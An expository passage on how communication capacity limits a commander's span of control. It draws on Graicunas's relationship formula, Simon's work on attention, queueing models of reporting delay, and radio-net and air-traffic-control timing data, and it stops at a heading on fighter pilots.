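# Communication Channel Capacity as a Limit on Span of Command

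## Span of control and the view of command as information processing

Span of control is the number of subordinates whom one person directs without an intermediary. A battalion commander with five company commanders has a span of five, however many soldiers the companies hold. Span determines how many levels and superiors a hierarchy needs. If 4,096 people work at the bottom and every superior directs four subordinates, the organisation needs six levels of superiors and 1,365 people to fill them. If every superior directs eight, it needs only four levels and 585 people. Messages also pass through fewer people in the flatter organisation, and Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a monograph for the US Army War College, lists fewer omissions and misinterpretations among its advantages. Since wider spans need fewer superiors and speed up communication, something else must limit how wide they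 can become.

Communication is one possible limit on span of command. A commander can direct only as many people as he has time to hear, read, decide for and answer. Here, a report is any message from a subordinate that the superior must take in, whether spoken, written or shown on a screen, including a request for permission. The report rate is the number of reports one subordinate sends per hour, and handling time is how long one report occupies the radio or the person dealing with it. A radio net is a group of stations sharing one radio channel. Only one station can usefully speak at a time, so if five company commanders share a net, four must wait while one talks. Channel capacity is the most information that a link or a person can pass on per unit of time with acceptable error.

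### Channel capacity

The idea of capacity comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described every communication system as a chain. A source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal, and a receiver turns it back into a message for its destination, a person or a machine. Shannon measured information by the number of possible messages from which one is chosen. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, and a choice among 32 carries five, because five yes-or-no answers can identify one item in 32. A teletype, a typewriter that prints at the far end of a line, therefore has a capacity of 5n bits per second if it has 32 symbols and can send n of them each second.

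For channels whose symbols differ in length, such as the dots and dashes of Morse code, Shannon counted N(T), the number of different signals that fit into a duration T. He defined capacity as the limit of log N(T)/T as T grows. Morse telegraphy has a capacity of about 0.54 bits per unit of time, where a dot and the gap after it take two units. Capacity is a maximum rate, and actual traffic may run far below it. Shannon also proved that suitable coding can make errors on a noisy channel as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, and that no coding can do so above it.

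However, the bit is a poor measure of a commander's work. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, which works for a telegraph line because a word's importance doesn't affect how much of the line's capacity it uses. But a request to open fire near a village may take three seconds to transmit and ten minutes to consider. Handling time is the more useful measure for the people in the chain, and a person's "capacity" means something like reports per hour, which varies with the content of the reports.

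### Hamilton's working day and Graicunas's formula

Explanations of the limits on span of control predate information theory. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, published the soldiers' rule of thumb in 1921, and *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the passage for students of management. Hamilton held that a human brain works best when it handles three to six others, and he based his argument on the length of the working day. He reasoned that a man who divides his work between two capable heads of branches will not have enough to do, because they will seldom need to refer to him, while three will keep him fairly busy and six will give most bosses ten hours' work. As a bad example, he cited a politician who ran Munitions with seventeen sub-chiefs, all with direct access to him, and who nearly died of overwork and held everyone else up.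 He added that the group can be larger where each member's responsibility is smaller, with about three near the top of an organisation and about six near the bottom.

Hamilton's argument is already about communication traffic, though he took no measurements. He argues that subordinates fill the boss's day by coming to him.

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, looked for a firmer theoretical basis. His paper appeared in March 1933, and Nickols (2012), in *Span of Control*, notes that the British management writer Lyndall Urwick helped him formulate it. Graicunas appealed first to the "span of attention", the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, which he put at about six (the psychologist George Miller's better-known "seven, plus or minus two" came in 1956). He then added his own argument that a superior who counts only his subordinates underestimates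 his burden. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has two direct single relationships, one with each man alone. He also has two direct group relationships, because he deals with Dick while Harry is present and with Harry while Dick is present. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick are two cross relationships, which Tom must bear in mind whenever he leaves the pair to work something out. Two subordinates thus give six relationships.

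With n subordinates there are n single relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships. For the group relationships, Graicunas took every combination of two or more subordinates and counted it once for each member. Each subordinate can appear alongside any selection of his n − 1 colleagues except the empty one, so there are n(2^(n−1) − 1) of these. The three kinds add up to

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

Four subordinates give 4 × (8 + 3) = 44 relationships, five give 5 × (16 + 4) = 100, and eight give 8 × (128 + 7) = 1,080. Graicunas also gave a lower count, which includes each pair and each combination only once.

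| Subordinates | Single | Cross | Group | Total | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |

A fifth subordinate adds a quarter to the number of subordinates and 127 per cent to the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that nobody should directly supervise more than five people, and most probably only four. (Rogers writes that he recommended no particular number, but the 1937 text does.)

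Graicunas assumed the limit of four subordinates rather than deriving it from his formula. He set the most that one supervisor can watch at 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are the figures for four subordinates. If he had applied the six-item span of attention to the relationships, the limit would have been two subordinates. The sharp rise in relationships from four subordinates to five also depends heavily on the group term. Without it the total is n², and the fifth subordinate raises it from 16 to 25, an increase of 56 per cent with no obvious threshold.

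A more serious problem with Graicunas's count is that a possible relationship need not produce any messages. Eight people can form 247 groups of two or more, but no superior meets with all of them, and a group that never meets sends him nothing. Rogers observed that Graicunas left out how often the relationships are active and how serious they are. This omission can reverse the ranking of which group of subordinates is the heavier burden. Four subordinates who each report every five minutes send 48 reports an hour, while ten who each report hourly send ten. Graicunas's count makes the ten more than a hundred times the heavier burden, with 5,210 relationships against 44, but they take up about a fifth as much radio time if the reports are equally long.

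Graicunas partly recognized that a commander's load depends on how much subordinates' tasks affect one another. He exempted routine work, and he wrote that the effect of adding subordinates is much weaker where their tasks do not touch. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led uniform infantry brigades with no regular cross relationships. Urwick kept the same condition in his own rule, which allowed five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks". In terms of messages, this is a sensible claim about coordination traffic, the messages that exist because subordinates' tasks affect one another. Two companies that must use the same bridge have things to settle that two companies in separate valleys do not. Interlocking work raises the report rate, but the size of the increase has to be measured and cannot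 be calculated by counting combinations of subordinates.

In practice, many managers have more subordinates than the formula suggests they could handle. Rogers cites a 1951 survey for the American Management Association in which more than half of 100 large companies had nine or more executives reporting to the president. By the formula, nine subordinates create 2,376 relationships. The polling firm Gallup puts the median team today at five or six people per manager, in line with Hamilton's advice, but it also finds that 13 per cent of managers oversee 25 or more, and for 25 the formula gives about 419 million relationships. The survey figures count formal reporting lines and don't measure how well managers direct their subordinates. Still, teams of 25 would be impossible if the manager's burden grew as Graicunas thought.

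Some firms deliberately widened spans to change how much subordinates referred upward. Rogers describes how the retailer Sears, Roebuck placed 13 regional vice-presidents under its president so that he could not supervise them closely and they would have to make more decisions themselves. In that case the span determined the report rate, whereas the report rate is usually used to explain the span. The superior's habits also affect the span. Sears moved store managers who liked to work through intermediate supervisors into stores that had none, hoping they would keep that structure, but the managers recreated the intermediate posts.

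### Attention as the scarce resource

*Journey of a concept* (Zoller and Muldoon, 2020) traces a decline in research on span of control since the 1970s. In the same years, another approach was gaining ground, which starts from information and treats the number of subordinates as a consequence. In *Command and Control for War and Peace*, Coakley defines command and control as the functions and systems an executive uses to make decisions and see them carried out. He notes that behavioural scientists regard all this as information processing, while engineers think of radios and computers. He asks the reader to imagine a general who is fighting blind because his screens have gone blank and his radios have fallen silent. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, worried about the opposite case, in which every device works and too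 much information arrives.

In a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist (2015) reprints at length, Simon argues that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, just as rabbits use up lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Simon advised his friends to count the hours they spent reading a newspaper as part of its cost.

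The scarcity of attention has a psychological basis. In a 1967 paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls*, Simon argued that the mind does one thing at a time when a task needs attention, and can hold only a few items in view at once. On that account, a superior with eight subordinates attends to one while the other seven wait, much as stations on a radio net wait while one transmits.

*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and other officials who read the messages could cope with the larger volume. The change moved the backlog from the machines to the readers.

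Simon drew a design rule from this, which the essay *Information and Attention* reproduces. A new computer or staff section saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". It may store information that others would otherwise have had to receive, or turn its input into something that takes less time to absorb. Either way it acts as a filter, meaning a person, level of command or program that receives many reports and passes on fewer or shorter ones. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, was more cautious. He was willing to accept some redundancy to keep relevant information from being lost at a single filter. Simon's premise has still lasted well. *Attention and Organizations*, a review of the field by Jonaityte and Warglien, opens with it and goes on to discuss how control systems, communication, governance and incentives steer attention inside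 firms.

### Where the messages come from

In 1974 the American organisation theorist Jay Galbraith attributed the number of messages in an organisation to uncertainty, which he defined as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. If planners understand a task completely, they can settle everything beforehand, and nobody needs to consult anybody during the work. The less they know at the start, the more the organisation must find out and decide during the work, and the more information its members must exchange.

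Organisations meet this in steps. They write rules for the situations they can foresee. They send the exceptions up to a common superior. When the exceptions become too many for him, they set targets and let subordinates choose how to reach them. If uncertainty goes on rising, exceptions overwhelm the hierarchy even so, and Galbraith saw four remedies. Two of them reduce the need to process information, and the other two increase the capacity to do it. (The military illustrations here are not his.)

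Slack resources reduce the need to process information. If an attack plan leaves a spare hour between phases, a battalion can run forty minutes late without anyone having to warn its neighbours, but the attack takes longer. Self-contained tasks also reduce the need. A unit with its own engineers and transport does not have to negotiate for them, though some of its engineers will sit idle while another unit goes short. An organisation can increase its capacity by investing in vertical information systems, the clerks, computers and links that carry information up the hierarchy and condense it. The ministry's line printers delivered information without condensing it. An organisation can also create lateral relations, so that people at the same level settle matters between themselves. These range from two captains talking directly to each other to liaison officers and standing teams. The superior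 then receives fewer reports, but his subordinates spend more time in discussion. An organisation that chooses none of the four gets slack by default, because deadlines slip and standards fall until it can process the information that remains.

Galbraith's theory gives no way to calculate how many reports a given amount of uncertainty will produce, and later revisions added other causes, such as the characteristics of the people involved and relations between departments. But it can explain why the same five companies may be easy to direct in barracks and more than one commander can manage during a contested river crossing. Graicunas's formula cannot explain this difference, because it gives 100 possible relationships in both cases.

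### The path of a single report

When a company commander sees vehicles on a road and reports them, the exchange with headquarters has five stages. The first is sending, in which he puts what he sees into words and transmits it, which takes time from running his own company. In the channel stage, the message waits until the net is free and then occupies it while he speaks. The third stage is reading, which here includes listening. Someone at headquarters takes in the message and fits it to what is already known. Headquarters then decides whether anything must change, and finally replies with an order, a question or just an acknowledgement.

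Shannon's chain covers the first two stages and ends at the destination, where most of the commander's work begins. In Deutsch's account of attention, a person must then notice what matters, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. Each stage takes its own time, and the one that can handle the fewest reports per hour sets the limit for the whole path. The stages can also interfere with one another. A reply usually goes back over the same net, so a report that needs an answer occupies the channel twice, and a question from headquarters leads to another report.

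## How message load sets a maximum number of subordinates

Suppose each subordinate sends a commander six reports an hour, and each report takes him a minute to handle. One subordinate then takes up a tenth of his time, and ten take up all of it. An eleventh would add to a backlog he can never clear. The limit depends on utilisation, the share of available time that a stage (here, the commander) is busy.

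If N subordinates each send r reports an hour, and each report has a handling time of h hours, their reports keep the stage busy for N·r·h of every hour. Messages from the commander's own superior and from neighbouring units take up a further share, u0, however many subordinates he has. Utilisation is therefore

u = u0 + N·r·h.

If utilisation must stay at or below a ceiling u_max, the span can be at most

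N ≤ (u_max − u0)/(r·h).

With no outside messages and a ceiling of 100 per cent, a commander can direct at most ten subordinates if each sends six reports an hour and each report takes a minute to handle. These figures, like those in the section's other worked examples, are illustrative, but the relation between them is general. Halving either the report rate or the handling time doubles the maximum, so nobody can calculate it without knowing both.

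*Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998), a study for the US Army, assumes that the workload of command rises directly with the number of subordinate units. Its interviews with 55 officers suggest that the number is often not what troubles commanders most. Five brigade commanders had between six and eleven units each, and the only one who called the number a hindrance had nine. Officers who described combat missions, most of them exercises, rated how various factors had affected command, from −3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier). The complexity of the environment averaged −1.68, while organisational structure, which includes the number of units, averaged +0.83. In the formula, bad terrain and poor intelligence would affect r and h, because they give subordinates more to ask about and make each answer harder to find. The interview evidence rests on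 officers' recollections rather than counts of messages.

The same interviews illustrate the fixed load u0. Three commanders of divisional support commands, which supply and maintain the rest of a division, each had seven subordinate units and no difficulty with that number, but the number of units they had to support hindered them. Requests from those units come from outside the command, so they take up the commander's time even when no subordinate reports. If these requests took 30 per cent of a commander's hour, the maximum in the example would fall from ten subordinates to seven.

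### Waiting

In the example, a commander with nine subordinates has enough time on average to handle every report, with six minutes free in each hour. Reports still queue because they arrive at uneven intervals. Three may come in the same minute and none in the next ten, and he cannot use the idle minutes to handle reports that have not yet arrived.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, treats the supervisor as the server in a waiting line, like a clerk at a counter. In the simplest version, one server takes reports in order of arrival. Reports arrive at random and independently of one another. Many take a short time to handle and a few take a long time, and the time already spent on a report does not help predict how much longer it will take.

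The mean wait follows in a few lines. Let L be the average number of reports in the system, either waiting or in progress. A new report finds L others ahead of it, each needing h on average, and then needs h itself, so its total time in the system is T = (L + 1)h. The average number present also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each report stays, a result known as Little's law. The arrival rate times h is the utilisation u, so L·h = u·T. Substituting this gives T = u·T + h, and hence T = h/(1 − u). Subtracting the report's own handling time leaves a mean wait of

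W = h·u/(1 − u).

With five subordinates in the example, utilisation is 50 per cent and a report waits one minute on average. The average wait rises to four minutes with eight subordinates and nine minutes with nine. The ninth subordinate increases traffic by an eighth but more than doubles the wait. With ten, the queue keeps growing.

Some reports wait much longer than the average. With five subordinates, about 4 per cent of reports wait more than five minutes. With eight, 29 per cent wait that long. With nine, 55 per cent do, and one report in eight waits more than twenty minutes. The commander also has little time to think. With nine subordinates, he handles reports for an average of ten minutes before getting a break, and about one stretch in twenty lasts more than forty minutes.

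How high to set u_max depends on how long a report can afford to wait. Turning the formula round, a tolerable mean wait of w gives

u_max = w/(w + h).

If reports take a minute each and two minutes is the longest acceptable average wait, the ceiling on utilisation is 67 per cent and the span is six. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) similarly recommends planning repair robots for 60 to 70 per cent utilisation, because near 100 per cent there is no limit to how badly a burst of work or a broken robot can disrupt the service. Another way to set the ceiling is to weigh supervisors' time against delay. *A Production Function for Organizations Doing Case Work* does this for supervisors of case workers, using the simplest queue and treating average delay as a measure of quality. A wider span saves supervisors' time but increases delay, and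 the best span balances the two.

Much of the waiting comes from irregularity in how long reports take and when they arrive. If every report took exactly one minute, the mean wait would be half as long, so reports to the commander with eight subordinates would wait an average of two minutes instead of four. If the reports also arrived on a fixed timetable with no overlaps, none would have to wait as long as the commander could handle an hour's reports within the hour.

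DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, compared a queueing model with the record of a real air warfare coordinator in a simulated naval scenario. A task reached him about every 42 seconds. He needed about 3.6 seconds to select it and 16.8 seconds to carry it out, so he was busy about 48 per cent of the time. Tasks waited 20.27 seconds on average, and the model predicted 20.4.

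In their model, the operator studied his other displays when no task was waiting, and a new task had to wait until he had finished looking. This delay accounts for roughly eight of the twenty seconds. The simple formula leaves out this delay, but it also assumes handling times that vary more than his did. It gives about 19 seconds for the same data only because these two errors nearly cancel.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on one person and 46 tasks, and because DiVita and colleagues fitted the spread of handling times to the data they were predicting. Their first version, which used a standard assumption about that spread, predicted 24.55 seconds. They also took the selection time and the time on other displays from a separate computer model of the operator. Still, the waits were about as long as one would expect for a single server with random arrivals,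 even though the operator was busy less than half the time.

### Coordination traffic

So far each subordinate has added the same load, however many others there are. Coordination traffic does not behave like this, because it depends on pairs. Suppose each subordinate sends half a message an hour about each of the others (to ask for a road, say, or to warn of fire across a boundary), and the commander has to deal with it. N subordinates form N(N − 1) ordered pairs, in which A's message about B counts separately from B's about A. If each ordered pair produces c messages an hour, utilisation becomes

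u = u0 + N·r·h + c·N(N − 1)·h.

Six subordinates who each send six reports an hour produce 36 messages. The 30 ordered pairs among them add half a message each, which brings the total to 51 an hour and utilisation to 85 per cent. With seven subordinates, the total rises to 63 messages an hour, which exceeds the capacity of 60.

| Subordinates | Utilisation, reports only | Mean wait, minutes | Utilisation with coordination traffic | Mean wait, minutes |
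|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.7 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 67% | 2 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 | 85% | 5.7 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.3 | 105% | no stable queue |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 127% | no stable queue |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 150% | no stable queue |
| 10 | 100% | no stable queue | 175% | no stable queue |

The number of ordered pairs equals Graicunas's count of cross relationships, but here each pair also has a message rate. Coordination traffic grows roughly with the square of the span, which lowers the limit in this example from nine subordinates to six.

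Coordination traffic also reduces what a commander gains from faster communication. Cutting the time to handle a message from a minute to thirty seconds raises the number of subordinates he can have before messages take up all his time from nine to nineteen without coordination traffic, but only from six to ten with it.

The quadratic term assumes that every subordinate must coordinate with every other, which is often untrue. Companies spread along a front deal mainly with the companies on either side. Eight companies in a line have seven neighbouring pairs, or 14 ordered pairs, and at half a message each they add seven messages an hour instead of 28. Utilisation is then 92 per cent, which is uncomfortable but possible. The officers whom Ford and colleagues interviewed found that coordinating with other units made command harder, but the interviews provide no rate to substitute for c.

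### One person or several stages

The maximum also depends on who does the work at each stage of a report's path. Suppose a report takes 20 seconds to transmit, 40 seconds to take in and mark on the map, and 60 seconds to decide on, and the reply takes another 20 seconds on the net. If the commander does everything himself, each report takes him 140 seconds, so he can handle about 25 an hour, enough for four subordinates who send six each. The operator in DiVita and colleagues' study was in this position, because the time he spent selecting a task added to the time he spent doing it.

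Now suppose a radio operator handles the net, an assistant keeps the map and the commander only decides. All three can work on different reports at the same time. The radio operator and the assistant each spend 40 seconds on a report and could handle 90 an hour. The commander spends 60 seconds and can handle only 60, so he sets the limit, and ten subordinates would fill his time. The formula therefore uses the longest handling time when different people do the stages, and the sum of the times when one person does them all.

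A faster radio widens the span only if it saves time at the slowest stage. If transmission and reply take half as long, the commander who works alone goes from about 25 reports an hour to 30. The commander with two assistants still handles 60, because he was already the slowest stage. His subordinates get their answers a little sooner, but he cannot take on more subordinates. The foreign ministry's line printers likewise did not increase the number of messages it could handle, because its readers were the slowest stage.

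A helper who shortens the slowest stage raises the limit, but only until another stage becomes the slowest. If better preparation cut each of the commander's decisions to 30 seconds, the limit would rise from 60 reports an hour to 90, and the net and the map would then set it. Separate stages can also add delay, because a report can now wait at each of three desks.

### Bursts

The queueing formula describes the long run, when reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate. In a crisis, reports are neither independent nor steady, because all the subordinates see the same event and call at once.

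If eight subordinates each report for one minute every hour, the net is busy 13 per cent of the time, and the average wait according to the formula is about nine seconds. If all eight call in the same minute because shelling has begun, the first gets through at once, the last waits seven minutes, and the average wait is three and a half minutes. These waits can't be predicted from the average load, because they depend only on how many subordinates call together and how long each one talks.

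A longer surge leaves a backlog that continues after the surge ends. If five subordinates each send six one-minute reports an hour, the commander's utilisation is 50 per cent. If their report rate then triples for twenty minutes, thirty reports arrive but the commander can handle only twenty, so ten remain. Once the rate returns to normal, he has half his time free for the backlog and needs another twenty minutes to clear it. A report that arrives just as the surge ends waits about ten minutes.

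New York's emergency services faced a surge in radio traffic on 11 September 2001. Lawson (2003) reported in *Fire Service Technologies and Guidelines*, a progress briefing from the federal investigation into the World Trade Center disaster, that their radio systems appeared to work well in normal operations before the attack. After the first aircraft struck, traffic peaked at about five times its normal level and then held at about three times, according to Lawson (2005) in *The Emergency Response Operations*. At those multiples, a channel normally busy 20 per cent of the time would be fully occupied at the peak, and one normally busy 35 per cent of the time would still have more traffic than it could carry after the peak.

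Between a third and a half of the radio messages during the surge were incomplete or impossible to understand. On one police channel, the share of traffic that listeners could understand perfectly fell from 60 per cent before the attack to 8 per cent during operations. Some of the new messages were requests to stay off the air or complaints that messages were being cut off. Overload can thus create more traffic, especially since lost messages have to be sent again. Messages also failed because steel and concrete weakened the signals and stuck microphones blocked some channels.

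The value of r that matters for planning is therefore its value in a crisis. If the report rate in the first example triples to 18 an hour, three subordinates bring utilisation to 90 per cent and a fourth raises it to 120 per cent. A commander with eight subordinates would manage fairly comfortably on most days but lose control in a crisis.

Coke and Greene (1984), in *A Decision Aid for Addressing Supervisor Span of Control Problems*, studied how combat intensity affects the number of missile launchers one platoon leader can control. The US Army had not yet built the launcher, so they had no platoon to observe. Instead, they listed 23 tasks of a leader in a similar rocket unit and asked four experts how often each would arise and how long it would take. A computer then generated the tasks at random intervals, and the simulated leader worked on one at a time, taking the most urgent first.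 Coke and Greene simulated thirty 12-hour periods for each combination of platoon size and combat intensity.

In moderate combat, a leader with one or two launchers had about three tasks waiting by the twelfth hour. With three or four launchers he had between six and seven, and with five nearly twelve. In intense combat he had almost ten tasks waiting with a single launcher, and about twenty with four or five. Coke and Greene concluded that three launchers were reasonable and that nobody should have more than four. They suspected, though, that the intensity of combat would affect the workload more than the number of launchers would.

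The published task times support this. Moving a platoon of three launchers takes 168 minutes of the leader's time. The experts expected three moves a day in moderate combat and six in intense combat, so moves alone would take 35 and 70 per cent of his time respectively. All his tasks together would take about 73 per cent of his time in moderate combat and nearly 120 per cent in intense combat, so even the recommended three launchers would be too many in a long and intense fight. A smaller span would not have been enough, because a leader with one launcher also fell behind. He would have had to delegate some tasks or do them faster. These results depend on the experts' guesses, although the officer in charge of the project said that a separate set of data pointed to a similar span.

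### What the formula leaves out

In the simple queue, the commander handles reports in order of arrival, but real headquarters handle urgent ones first. Suppose a quarter of the 48 reports an hour reaching the commander with eight subordinates are urgent. If he finishes his current report before turning to any urgent one that is waiting, urgent reports wait one minute on average and routine ones wait five. The overall average is still four minutes. Priorities therefore shorten the wait for urgent reports without adding capacity. They work only while most reports are routine, and in a crisis nearly every sender believes his report is urgent.

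The formula also treats a fuel return and a warning of an ambush the same if both take a minute. Under the formula, a commander who ignores half his messages could direct twice as many subordinates, with no account taken of what he missed. The formula also covers only one superior, so it cannot give the best span for a whole hierarchy, where each level changes what the next one receives.

Handling time is not constant either. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of systems whose performance depends on how hard they have recently worked, notes that the efficiency of human operators varies with arousal and fatigue. A tired commander takes longer over each report, which raises his utilisation and leaves him less time to recover. After ten hours of fighting, he may be able to handle fewer subordinates than the formula gives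 for a fresh commander. A commander who has been idle all night may also be slow with the first report.

Finally, the formula assumes that subordinates keep reporting at the same rate however long they wait for an answer. Some subordinates must stop work until they get one, and they send no reports in the meantime. The queue can then never be longer than the number of subordinates, and overload appears as idle subordinates rather than a growing backlog of reports. This is usually the case for robots, where the relevant measure is fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep busy.

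## The radio net as a shared channel

The relation between span, report rate and handling time applies to a radio net as well as to the commander, with airtime as the handling time. Orders and questions from headquarters also use airtime.

### How an exchange works

An ordinary tactical radio cannot send and receive at the same time, so the operator hears nothing from the net while he holds down the switch to talk. He first listens for a gap, then calls the station he wants and gives his own call sign. When the other operator answers that he is ready, the caller sends his message and the other operator acknowledges it. If a mistake would be dangerous, as with a target's map reference, the other operator reads the message back and the caller confirms or corrects it.

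One station, usually at the senior headquarters, acts as the net control station. On a free net, stations call one another whenever they hear a gap. On a directed net, they must first ask the control station, which decides who speaks next. Asking permission uses airtime, but it prevents two stations from talking at once and lets urgent reports go first.

Read-back also takes airtime, but it catches errors that an acknowledgement would not. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the German cruiser Elbing reported one British armoured cruiser in sight. According to the US Naval War College's *Jutland Messages* (1932), a timed log of signals from both sides, the German ships that received the report decoded it as 24 to 26 battleships.

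Air traffic control provides good measurements of how long exchanges take, because a controller talks to many aircraft on one frequency and pilots read his instructions back. Prinzo and McClellan (2005), in *Terminal Radar Approach Control*, timed 7,989 transmissions at the five busiest American facilities that guide aircraft to and from large airports. The transmissions came from the busiest quarter-hours of their recordings, about ten hours in total. In one exchange, a controller took 2.5 seconds to tell a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot began his read-back 0.4 seconds later and finished it in 1.5 seconds. The whole exchange took 4.4 seconds, about a third of which was the read-back.

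The average transmission lasted 2.8 seconds, and half of the gaps between transmissions were shorter than about half a second. With gaps that short, two people sometimes start transmitting at the same time, and neither can hear the other. The two signals may cancel each other out, or the stronger may drown out the weaker. Occasionally the end of one message is joined to the start of another, and listeners hear a complete but false instruction.

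Prinzo and McClellan found 178 transmissions, 2.2 per cent of the total, that disrupted communication or could have done so. Pilots and controllers exchanged 140 extra messages to clear up the problems. Aircraft that suffered a disruption exchanged 14.5 messages on average, against 9.9 for the rest. These extra messages explain only part of the difference, because an aircraft that exchanges more messages also has more chances of a disruption. But they do add to the traffic, as repeated messages did on New York's emergency channels in 2001.

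### How many stations fit on a net

A net cannot be busy all the time, because people need gaps to think, act and notice that the channel is free. Dai, Liu and Hansen tried to estimate the practical limit (*In Search of the Upper Limit to Air Traffic Control Communication*, 2018). They used ten months of recordings from the control tower at New York's John F. Kennedy airport and measured how much of each of 83,280 five-minute periods contained speech.

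They modelled the measured share as the smaller of two quantities. One is the share of time that people would spend talking if nothing limited them, which depends on traffic, wind, visibility and the runways in use. The other is a ceiling that varies from one period to the next. The ceiling averaged 61 per cent, and in the model it lies between 40 and 81 per cent in 95 per cent of periods.

This figure is uncertain because the recordings merged two tower frequencies and the model cannot distinguish a full frequency from a fully occupied controller. The ceiling also tended to be higher when there was unusually much to say, so people seem to have fitted in more speech under pressure. The ceiling rarely mattered in practice. The model predicts that without it, speech would have filled an average of 38.2 per cent of the time instead of 37.5.

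Still, the timings from the approach facilities point to a similar level. At their average length, the 7,989 transmissions fill about 63 per cent of the ten hours. In its busiest hour, New York's approach control had 1,355 transmissions, or one every 2.7 seconds, and speech filled roughly four-fifths of the time. A net can evidently stay that busy for a while if its users are professionals exchanging short standard phrases.

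A military report usually takes longer than an instruction to descend. Suppose the call-up, the answer and the acknowledgement take 2.8 seconds each and the report itself takes 15. With half-second gaps, the exchange occupies the net for about 25 seconds. If the receiver reads the whole report back instead of just acknowledging it, the exchange takes about 37 seconds. With a ceiling of 60 per cent, the net offers 36 minutes of talk an hour, enough for the following numbers of subordinates:

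| Reports per subordinate per hour | 25-second exchange | 37-second exchange with read-back |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 9 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 |

The length and frequency of reports are assumptions. The table also leaves out orders from headquarters, so real nets would hold fewer subordinates. Under these assumptions, a net with room for 14 subordinates on a quiet day has room for only three or four in a crisis, when accuracy also matters most.

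The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for aircraft. At the approach facilities, each aircraft accounted for about 11 transmissions, or 31 seconds of airtime, so a frequency that is 60 per cent busy could serve about 70 aircraft an hour. That means about 12 aircraft are on the frequency at any one time if each stays for ten minutes, or about 20 if each stays for 17. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives 20 aircraft on the frequency at once as an example limit for a sector, the block of airspace that a controller or small team handles. It also advises leaving a margin. In its illustration, controllers who could safely handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic might plan for 38 if aircraft arrive in waves, or 30 if many are climbing and descending.

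However, the number of aircraft can be a poor measure of radio traffic. Dallas–Fort Worth's approach controllers served 85 aircraft in their sampled hour with 774 transmissions, about nine for each aircraft. New York's served only 65 aircraft but needed 1,355 transmissions, which was 75 per cent more in total and almost 21 for each aircraft.

The controller may also reach his limit before the frequency is full. Welch (2015) modelled the capacity of sectors that handle aircraft between airports and treats the controller's workload as the main determinant. In his model, recurring tasks create far more work than handing aircraft over to the next sector, and in very small sectors, keeping aircraft apart creates the most work. Traffic managers can relieve a crowded frequency by splitting its sector in two, which adds a second frequency and usually a second controller but leaves each controller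 less room to separate aircraft.

### A net for each level of command

Armies divide their radio traffic by level of command. A battalion with five companies of four platoons has 25 subordinate commanders. If each reported six times an hour on one net, in 25-second exchanges, they would need 104 per cent of the available time. If the battalion has one net for its five company commanders and each company has another for its four platoons, reports at the same rate fill 21 per cent of the time on the battalion net and 17 per cent on each company net.

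The drawback is that every company commander must listen to two nets. He takes orders from his superior and reports back on the battalion net, and he directs his platoons on the company net. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2013), a short article on a military news site, describes Western tank commanders who deal with up to five nets at once: the intercom inside the tank, their own unit's net, their superior's net, and one each for artillery and air support.

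Dividing the traffic among more nets therefore adds airtime, but the limit becomes how much a commander can listen to at once. If the report rate triples in a crisis, the battalion net in the example is busy 63 per cent of the time and the company net 50 per cent, which both nets can just about carry. But if their traffic is independent, the company commander hears two people talking at once for 31 per cent of the time and has silence for only 19 per cent. The overlap would probably be worse in a real crisis, because the same event would generate traffic on both nets.

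Air traffic controllers face the same difficulty. In the aviation magazine Flying, a controller writes that working several frequencies is not easy when people talk on more than one, and that he often deals with faster aircraft first because they will leave his airspace sooner. Setting this order determines who waits, but it doesn't increase the amount of speech he can follow. Text messages can stay on a screen until someone has time to read them.

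A superior with a quiet net of his own may also fill it with questions. *Information Systems*, a chapter of a 1990s US Army field manual, quotes a 1994 newsletter reporting a general view that higher headquarters wanted information faster than subordinate commanders could provide it. So the rate of reporting depends partly on the superior, and extra channels can raise it.

Splitting a net also cuts off people who would have learned something by listening. When one company reports a minefield on the battalion net, the other four hear the warning without any extra airtime. If each company had a private link to headquarters, somebody there would have to recognise that the others needed the warning and send it four more times.

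The same problem arises between platoons on either side of a company boundary. They may be 300 metres apart, but a warning from one to the other goes up its own company net, across the battalion net and down the neighbouring company's net. That takes three exchanges, or 75 seconds of airtime, plus the wait for each net, and each commander who relays the warning may leave out details. Separate nets suit units whose tasks do not affect each other, but units that share a road or a boundary then have to transmit information they would have overheard on a shared net. However, a shared net takes up attention even when it saves airtime, because everyone on it has to listen to reports that do not concern them.

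### Fighter pilots with voice and with Link 16
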